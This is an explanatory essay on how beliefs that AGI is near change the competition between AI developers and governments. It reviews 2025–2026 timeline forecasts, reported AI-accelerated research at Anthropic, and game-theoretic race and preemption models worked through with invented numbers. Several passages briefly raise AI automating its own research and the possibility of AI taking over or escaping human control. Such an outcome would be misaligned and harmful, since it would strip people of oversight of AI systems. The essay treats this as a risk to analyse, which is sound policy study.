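# How the Perceived Nearness of AGI Changes the AI Race

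## What it means for AGI to seem near, and who is racing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily important mental work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Neither term has an agreed test, and *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an essay by Mitre and Predd from the RAND think tank, describes the threshold to AGI as "unknown, potentially unknowable". People still estimate when AGI will arrive, and these estimates are called timelines. Forecasters usually state a timeline as a median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

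A race is competition in which each side speeds up because it fears that a rival will reach the goal first. A company that ships a better chatbot because customers will pay for it is competing, but it is racing in this sense only if a rival's progress makes it hurry.

Fear of a rival drives a race, so the race depends on what people believe, and beliefs about AGI have changed quickly. Mitre and Predd recall that in the mid-2010s few people expected AGI in their lifetimes. By November 2026, some prominent forecasters thought AI would probably be able to take over AI research during 2027. Perceived imminence is the belief that AGI will arrive within a few years. Whether or not it is correct, this belief can change what companies and governments do before any AGI exists.

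### Nearness, and beliefs about it

People who say that AGI is near may have any of four things in mind:

- how near AGI actually is, which depends on technical facts that nobody fully knows;
- how near a particular actor thinks it is;
- how near that actor thinks its rivals think it is;
- what everyone openly takes for granted, so that each actor believes it, knows that the others believe it, and knows that they know this. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

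An actor's beliefs about its rivals can alone change its behaviour. Suppose two companies, North and South, both expect AGI in ten years, and both run a year of safety tests on each new model. North then hears a false rumour that South now expects AGI in two years. Neither the technology nor North's own estimate has changed. But North now expects South to skip the tests and spend the year buying chips and hiring away researchers, so a year of testing seems likely to leave North further behind than before. North drops its tests. South sees North hurrying, suspects that North has found something, and drops its own tests. Both now behave as if AGI were two years away, though neither had any reason to think so at the start.

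Openly acknowledging that AGI may be near has a different effect from believing it privately. A company that expects AGI soon, and thinks its rivals do not, has a reason to keep quiet and pull ahead. Once everyone acknowledges that AGI may be near, that reason weakens, and someone can propose a joint slowdown without first having to argue the point. In July 2026, staff and leaders of the major Western AI companies signed a statement, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, declaring that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

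Actors have to guess at each other's beliefs from little evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some internal figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post whose description reads, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Outside inspection helps only partly. The clearest example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR got unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Competitors therefore learned that Anthropic had accelerated but little about how, which gave them reason to worry without enough information to check the finding.

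### How timelines moved

By early 2025, the heads of the leading companies expected AGI sooner than most academics did. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of a rapid run-up to superintelligence, noted that the chiefs of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Yet more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported two explanations for the gap. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt pointed to the companies' big investments, which had to pay off. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge suggested that people who are optimistic about present methods are more likely to join the companies. Both may be true, and either would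 make a chief executive's timeline weak evidence on its own.

The AI 2027 team's estimates were unsteady. In the original scenario, 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though the team's medians were somewhat later. Around the end of 2025 those medians moved later still. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, explained that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. In the team's own scorecard, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

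Then the estimates moved earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The dates changed partly because of METR's data on the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete. The forecasters now thought this length was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by a new Claude model, and judged that full coding automation would require a task length of one year instead of three. By August, their dates had moved only slightly earlier since April, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

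In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better. Company leaders erred slightly in the other direction, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

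Individual forecasts missed by wide margins. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

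Todd's exercise is a limited guide to AGI. It covers measures such as benchmarks and revenue, and a year and a half of unusually fast progress favors those who predicted the most progress. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, which is evidence against treating benchmark scores as a direct measure of how near AGI is.

### What makes nearness believable now

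The public record shows faster AI progress since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research institute's index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast in the two most recent years as in the two before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that a Claude model could handle software tasks of four minutes in March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that.

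The figures that affected people most came from inside the laboratories. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise, which is one level below full autonomy. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the details within a day in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). No task that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, though AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic based this self-assessment on some 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

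*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed performance data, staffing and computing figures and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The doubling is uncertain, since the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which are less common in real research.

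Doubling the pace of AI progress would be a large change, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the improvements in method that get more out of the same computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those two count equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find brings the figure to about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Cotra calls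 the estimate very uncertain, but if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Forecasts moved within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Under their most aggressive model, less than three months old, the speed-up they now inferred had less than a 4% chance of happening. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*, for the defence trade outlet Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might come as soon as the following year.

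Agreement was far from complete. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, worried that some people were overreacting, and noted that many sceptics remained. Lifland and colleagues name the METR assessment as the biggest single reason they changed their minds, and many of the other revisions that month also responded to it. Several forecasters revising their views in response to one partly redacted document is much weaker evidence than the same number reaching that view separately.

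### Why the finish line moved

Mowshowitz observes that when people in the field talk about timelines now, they typically mean the time until some form of superintelligence. This shift had begun at the companies by January 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already describing superintelligence as the aim. Altman later said that OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

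The reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A developer that came second in a race to a fixed level of ability would have much the same technology some months later. But the first developer to automate AI research could use its system to build a better one and widen its lead while rivals were still catching up. This increases the first-mover advantage, the extra benefit of coming first rather than second. At the extreme, the lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) expects AI research to become automated from end to end and compares this step to crossing the Rubicon.

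AI may also fail to keep improving itself. Anthropic concedes that progress could flatten if scaling does not produce good research judgement, or if chips and electricity run short, though it thinks this is unlikely. A lead is also only worth having if it lasts, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. Even so, an actor who sees self-improvement as the prize will see less value in coming second than one who is waiting for AGI as a product.

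### The actors and their stakes

AI companies stand to gain most directly from AGI. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the frontier companies (leaving out Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eight times in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power to build better models, which bring in more revenue. A company that falls behind risks dropping out of this cycle. But a badly built AGI would harm its makers along with everyone else, so even the leader has something to lose by rushing.

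Staff share only some of their employers' interests. They gain if their company wins, but once it reached the milestone they are working towards, it would no longer want them. They also know things that outsiders do not, and they showed with the July statement that staff at rival firms could speak as a group.

Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into computing hardware and the energy to run it, and Barfield notes that short timelines help justify the spending. Investors lose if AGI comes late, or if it comes on time but is built by a company they don't own. A pause could hurt them in either case.

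The governments of the United States and China have military as well as economic stakes in AGI. Mitre and Predd point out that the prospect of AGI has arrived just as great powers have returned to open competition. The United States could lose a lead that it regards as a source of security, and China could face a rival it can no longer catch. Most other states have no frontier developer, so they depend on the leaders for access to the technology. They would also share the harm from any catastrophe, but they have little say over how carefully anyone builds AGI.

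An actor that believes AGI is near can respond in three ways. It can speed up, by buying more computing power, testing less or deploying sooner. It can attack a rival, with force, sabotage or a cyberattack, to keep that rival from becoming stronger later. Or it can seek restraint, by slowing down or asking others to slow down with it. Lifland and colleagues responded to their 2027 forecast by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A government that accepted the same forecast but expected its rival to cheat could speed up instead. One organisation can also do two of these at once. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, in the same autumn that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

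## Repeated-game models of how a shorter horizon affects restraint

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers one reason why the belief that AGI is near should change behaviour. Rivals who expect to face each other for decades have more to lose by breaking a truce than rivals who expect the contest to end in three years. Some formal models of the AGI race support this intuition, but in the best-known one, nearness can also help a truce survive. The model's algebra shows how the two cases differ.

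### Why a shared future can sustain restraint

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose two AI developers can each hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 2. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. By racing, a developer gets 3 rather than 2 if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 1 each, though they would each have got 2 if both had held back. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

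Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous enough to be worth only 1.5. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival who holds back, though racing is still the best reply to a rival who races. This is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. It has two equilibria, and both developers prefer the one in which they hold back. Each may still race, but only because it doesn't trust the other to hold back.

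Repetition can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the developers play the first game every year, and each follows a "grim trigger" strategy, holding back until the other races and then racing forever. A developer that races first gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. If the game continues after each year with probability p, the expected number of later years is p/(1−p). A developer therefore does at least as well by holding back if p is at least one half. The folk theorem extends this result to other games. It shows that players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation, as long as there is no last round that everyone knows about in advance.

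Mutual restraint breaks down if both developers know which round will be the last. If the game stops after year ten, neither can punish the other afterwards, so both race in year ten. Since they will race in year ten whatever happens, neither has a reason to hold back in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real people often cooperate for longer than this reasoning predicts. AGI has no announced date, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly, and restraint depends instead on how likely each year is to be the last.

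### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, applied this reasoning to two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risk. In the simplest version they choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

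- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second and adopting the technology later. It is positive, and the first-mover advantage is A − B.
- c is the shared catastrophe cost, which both countries bear if either of them accelerates.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first against a rival that accelerates. It is less than one half.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. One country's expected payoffs are then:

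| Its own choice | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1−x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1−x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A country whose rival accelerates will bear c in any case, so it does better to accelerate too and restore even odds. If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating raises the country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1−x. That gain is worth (0.5−x)(A−B), but the country then bears c. If (0.5−x)(A−B) is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint is as stable as mutual acceleration and better for both.

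A similar division appears in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post. In its model, a side that builds superintelligence either wins the race or loses control of what it built, and if nobody builds it, the status quo continues. The race becomes a coordination game once the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W+D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from losing control. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a side considering breaking a mutual pause compares winning with the status quo. How bad it would be to lose does matter in the RAND model, because AGI is coming anyway and a country that holds back may end up second.

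Abraham and colleagues then extend the game over multiple rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, so a small p means that AGI is near. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Each earns C per round if both stay at baseline and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns F and the other earns E. In the first version of this game, each country picks one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives.

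Call a country's expected AGI payoff u, its interim return v and its total expected payoff q. In any round, either AGI arrives and the country gets u, or it doesn't and the country gets v and faces the same prospect again:

q = (1−p)u + p(v + q)

Solving for q gives u + [p/(1−p)] × v. The fraction p/(1−p) is the expected number of rounds before the round in which AGI arrives, so q is the AGI payoff plus the expected interim returns.

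Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if a country does better by staying at baseline than by accelerating against a rival at baseline:

0.5A + 0.5B + [p/(1−p)] × C > (1−x)A + xB − c + [p/(1−p)] × F

Collecting terms and multiplying by (1−p)/p turns this into:

(1−p)/p × [(0.5−x)(A−B) − c] < C − F

The term in square brackets is the net gain, once AGI arrives, from having accelerated. C − F is a country's gain per round from holding back before then, and it is negative if accelerating gives a higher payoff during the wait. The factor (1−p)/p is the odds that AGI arrives in the current round, which rise as AGI gets nearer.

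### When nearness breaks a truce, and when it helps one

The numbers here are invented, because Abraham and colleagues give none. Suppose each round lasts a year, with A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 6. Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, or 10 after subtracting the shared harm. Suppose also that C − F = 2, perhaps because careful development produces more reliable products.

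With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, a country can expect 19 years of interim returns. Holding back gains it 38 over those years, compared with 10 from accelerating. With a 33% chance, it can expect only about two such years, so holding back gains about 4 and accelerating is better. The left side of the formula is about 0.5 in the first case and 4.9 in the second, against 2 on the right. The two sides are equal when the country can expect five such years, so restraint is an equilibrium only while the yearly chance of AGI is below one in six, or about 17%.

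If c is instead 20 and C − F is −1, accelerating earns an extra 1 a year during the wait, perhaps because faster releases win customers, but leaves a country 4 worse off when AGI arrives. With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, 19 years of extra returns outweigh the loss of 4, and the truce fails. With a 33% chance, two years of extra returns do not, and the truce can hold. The effect of nearness is now reversed, since restraint is an equilibrium only when the yearly chance exceeds 20%. A government in this position could reasonably speed up while AGI looks remote and then propose a truce as it approaches.

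In the remaining two combinations, accelerating is advantageous either at both stages, the wait and the end, or at neither. However near AGI is, restraint is not an equilibrium in the first case and is one in the second. Nearness matters when accelerating is advantageous at only one stage, because a shorter wait counts for less relative to the end.

This reading follows from the formula in the RAND report, but Abraham and colleagues mainly emphasise that countries will probably accelerate if the first-mover advantage exceeds the perceived risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable if it doesn't. They also list a high p, meaning a distant AGI, among the conditions that make cooperation easier, but under their formula this is true only when the term in square brackets is positive.

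I think the second example is only slightly reassuring, for two reasons. Restraint becomes possible there, but mutual acceleration usually remains an equilibrium too, and a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same. The news that makes AGI look near may also change the other quantities. For example, a belief in recursive self-improvement makes A larger. Raising A from 100 to 150 in the second example makes the gain from accelerating 26, which is more than the shared harm of 20, so restraint is not an equilibrium however near the date is.

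### Punishing a country that accelerates

In both examples a country that accelerates keeps its edge until AGI arrives, because its rival never responds. Abraham and colleagues also consider a grim trigger, under which any acceleration makes both countries accelerate from the next round onwards. Restraint then holds if:

c + [p/(1−p)] × (C − D) > (1−p)(0.5−x)(A−B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the truce. It takes on the shared harm and gets the interim returns of a race instead of those of joint restraint. The right side is what it gains, which now lasts for one round. Either AGI arrives in that round, while the country still has its edge, or it doesn't and the country gets F instead of D for that round.

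The threat of punishment can make restraint possible over a much wider range of yearly chances of AGI. If an accelerating country earns the same interim return whether or not its rival accelerates (D = F), restraint in the first example survives up to a yearly chance of 50% instead of 17%. In the second, it becomes possible from about 5% instead of 20%. But if AGI is almost certain to arrive in the current round, there is almost no chance of a later round in which to punish a rival. The condition for restraint then reduces to the one-shot comparison between c and (0.5−x)(A−B), with or without a grim trigger.

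Repeated play does not encourage restraint in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the competition more intense and less stable.

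This need not contradict the folk theorem. A threat of future punishment deters a country only if it expects to be vulnerable in the future, and a country that hopes for a decisive weapon may not expect to be. A similar factor could change the outcome in both RAND models. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation after adding risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or misaligned systems. These risks play much the same part as c does in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

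### Short and long roads to AI supremacy

Both RAND models assume that countries calculate their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models developers who imitate whoever is doing well. Pairs of developers work through a fixed number of steps towards "AI supremacy" in some field. Careful developers pay for safety measures at each step, while careless ones skip them and move s times as fast. Each step brings a small benefit and finishing first brings a large prize, but a careless developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything. It may also be found out at any step and lose that step's earnings. A third type starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move.

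The number of steps needed to reach the prize changes which behaviour spreads. In the paper's main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each step earns 4. Spread over 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the regular earnings, but over a million steps it is worth only a hundredth per step. With a 60% risk of disaster for developers who always ignore safety, those developers still take over when the prize is 100 steps away, while the careful and copying developers win out when it is a million steps away.

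Han and colleagues derive two thresholds for the risk of disaster when the prize is near. If all developers are careless, they reach the prize s times as fast as if all were careful, but they keep it only if no disaster occurs. Caution is therefore better for the group when the risk is above 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer also beats a careful one to the whole prize, so imitation of successful developers favours caution only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

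Rules that enforce caution help only when the risk is between 33% and 78%, where developers would all gain from being careful but carelessness spreads anyway. Above 78%, developers become careful without such rules, and below 33%, the rules reduce the group's earnings. When the horizon is long, caution can spread at some fairly low levels of risk even though speed would benefit the group more. Han and colleagues recommend that regulators encourage risk-taking in those cases. A regulator who mistook a short horizon for a long one could therefore encourage carelessness where it most needed restraining.

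These thresholds don't show how much risk of catastrophe a society should accept, because "social welfare" in the model is the developers' average payoff, and the most they can lose is their winnings. Spreading the loss among all the racers leaves the short-road thresholds unchanged, but social welfare still excludes people outside the race. If AGI could kill those people, a 30% risk would not be acceptable merely because the survivors would get their prize sooner.

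The results also depend on who competes with whom. The range in which regulation is needed grows when each race has more than two teams, since one careless team is enough to beat all the careful ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that every developer is equally connected to every other. When a few developers had many rivals and most had few, careless behaviour became much less common in both short and long races. Placing developers on a regular grid, where all have the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. A few very prominent companies work at the frontier of AI, so this might be grounds for optimism, though those companies also compete directly with one another.

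### How far the results depend on their assumptions

The RAND model keeps the yearly chance of AGI the same whatever the countries do, although the point of accelerating is to reach AGI sooner. In the first example, the chance was fixed at 20% and restraint failed, because four years of earning 2 more came to 8, less than the gain of 10 from accelerating. Suppose instead that the chance is 20% if both countries hold back but rises to a third if one accelerates, and let C = 5 and F = 3. A country that holds back now expects four years at 5, or 20 in total, while one that accelerates expects two years at 3, or 6. Accelerating means giving up 14 to gain 10, so restraint holds. This result depends on a prize being worth as much later as now, because the model does not discount later rounds. A country impatient for the benefits of AGI would count the earlier date as a reason to accelerate.

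A third developer that never joined the truce could also end it by bringing AGI nearer. In the first example, restraint is stable at a yearly chance of 15% and unstable at 20%, so such a rise could end the truce even if neither member had changed its view of the other.

In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), racing itself brings the end closer. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety does. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. In one illustration, safety moves at half of full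 speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. Pacing then becomes an equilibrium at an effective disaster rate of 0.5, and unconditional racing stops being one above 1.

In this model, patience favours pacing if the danger grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, because patient firms care more about the greater risks that come later. If the danger jumps to a fixed level and stays there, patience doesn't affect which equilibria exist. A firm that expects the present contest to end soon is in some ways like an impatient one, so the first case gives some support to the RAND example in which the nearness of AGI ends the truce. The support is limited because the firms in this model have no AGI prize to win and just earn more as their capabilities grow.

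Restraint also depends on what rivals can see. Abraham and colleagues assume complete information, but AI companies have internal models that outsiders cannot observe. When Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, a cheating firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if this delay is short enough. The delay matters more as AI development speeds up, because a few months can hide a larger lead.

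An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives each firm one irreversible decision, when to stop developing. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how likely a firm thinks it is that its rival is rational rather than a type that never stops. Every equilibrium is a race to disaster when trust is low, while stopping at once and racing forever are both possible when it is moderate. More transparency can make things worse here before it makes them better, because firms that can quickly confirm a rival's stop are tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

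The models also leave out most of what happens when actors disagree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers one kind of doubt, about whether superintelligence can be built. Two of its seven authors are from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the paper's model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Confidence that superintelligence can be built encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more situations, because neither state is sure that racing would succeed. Evidence that AGI is near probably removes some of that uncertainty, but it may also persuade states that the harm from losing control is large enough to make a pause rational.

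Differences over timelines can matter just as much. Suppose that in the first RAND example one country puts the yearly chance of AGI at 5% and the other at 33%. The country at 5% would keep the truce, but its rival would break it, and the country at 5% would then do best to accelerate too, so the shorter timeline determines what both do. In the second example, the longer timeline determines the outcome, because a country that thinks AGI is remote expects years of extra returns from accelerating. In either case, suspecting that the rival has such a timeline is enough to make a country accelerate, as it was for North and South.

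## Preemption models of why rivals may deploy a system they think dangerous

The models so far mostly concern how fast developers work, but near the end of a race, a developer must also decide whether to release a system it suspects is unsafe. In race models, preemption means deploying early to keep a rival from deploying first. This can be rational even for a developer that expects to lose by deploying, though that result depends on what would happen if nobody deployed.

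### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the problem, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

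If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous when it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that value is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The risk is higher with five because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it loses less by cutting safety. With two teams, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk.

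Better information makes this race more dangerous. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader cuts safety just enough to keep the runner-up from overtaking it, so the risk is higher when the race is close. For the two teams above, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to the no-information case, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers who think they are a year or two from AGI presumably believe they know much more. The model doesn't include time, but it suggests that the approach of AGI could raise the risk simply because the teams would know more about where they stand.

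Extra teams can reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. When cutting corners adds more speed relative to skill (a lower μ), extra teams raise the risk even if each team knows only its own capability.

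### Tan's two thresholds

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concentrates on the moment of deployment. Of two developers, the one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Five quantities determine what they get:

- V is the value of a working AGI.
- S is the follower's share of that value, so the leader keeps 1 − S.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
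- D is the shared catastrophe cost, which each developer bears in full if the AGI is not safe.
- I is the leader's investment cost.

Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1−π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1−π)D, is the same whether a developer leads or follows, so it cancels out when the developer compares the two. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1−2S)π), which Tan calls the preemption threshold. This threshold does not depend on D, so a developer that would deploy at the risk of a recession would also deploy at the risk of extinction if the probabilities were the same.

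The leader expects an actual gain only if V is above a second threshold, the survival threshold (I+(1−π)D)/((1−S)π), which does rise with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a developer deploys at an expected loss because following would be worse.

A larger D widens this region, measured as the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, by raising only its upper edge. (Tan subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.) In the basic model, a worse catastrophe makes some deployments that would have paid off lose on average, but it doesn't cause any additional deployments. So the algebra supports the claim that danger fails to deter developers, but not the stronger claim that danger speeds them up.

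Officials might reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### What a shorter horizon does to the thresholds

In this model, the probability that AGI is safe is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where e is now the mathematical constant, τ is the number of years of safety research before deployment and λ sets how quickly that research raises π. Suppose, for illustration, that I = 1, S = 0, D = 10 and λ = 0.2.

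| | 10 years of safety research | 2 years of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI is safe | 86% | 33% |
| Preemption threshold | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Survival threshold | 2.7 | 23.4 |

The shorter horizon makes the dangerous range about 13 times as wide. If AGI is worth 10, a leader expects to gain about 6.3 after ten years of research, but to lose 4.4 after only two. The follower would lose more, 6.7, so each developer still prefers to go first.

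The preemption threshold also rises, which has the opposite effect. If AGI is worth only 2, a developer with ten years of research would deploy it at an expected loss of about 0.6. With only two years of research, the developer would not deploy at all, because a system that will probably fail is not worth the drawbacks of going first.

This protection may be weak in practice. A belief in recursive self-improvement raises V, as it raises A in the RAND model. The preemption threshold is also proportional to I, and a developer that has already paid for its chips and training runs may have little left to spend before release. If I is 0.1 instead of 1, the preemption threshold after two years of research falls from 3.0 to 0.3, while the survival threshold falls only to 20.6.

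The effect of the horizon depends on λ as well as on its length in years. If AI tools made safety research five times as productive, two years of it would achieve what ten did before, and both thresholds would return to their ten-year values. In this model, a short timeline is dangerous to the extent that AI speeds up AGI development more than safety research.

### Developers who think they are safer than their rivals

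D cancels only if AGI would be equally safe in either developer's hands. Suppose that a developer thinks its own AGI has a better chance of being safe than its rival's. With S = 0, leading is then better than following by:

π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the harm that the developer believes it would prevent by deploying AGI before a more careless rival. In the two-year example, a developer that considers itself five percentage points safer has a preemption threshold of 1.5 instead of 3.0. At ten points the threshold is about zero, so the developer would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it, just to keep its rival from deploying one.

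In preemption models, a larger potential catastrophe encourages deployment, and the people who worry most about AI may be in the greatest hurry to deploy it. The premium on preempting rivals can also bring in new competitors. Tan cites Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

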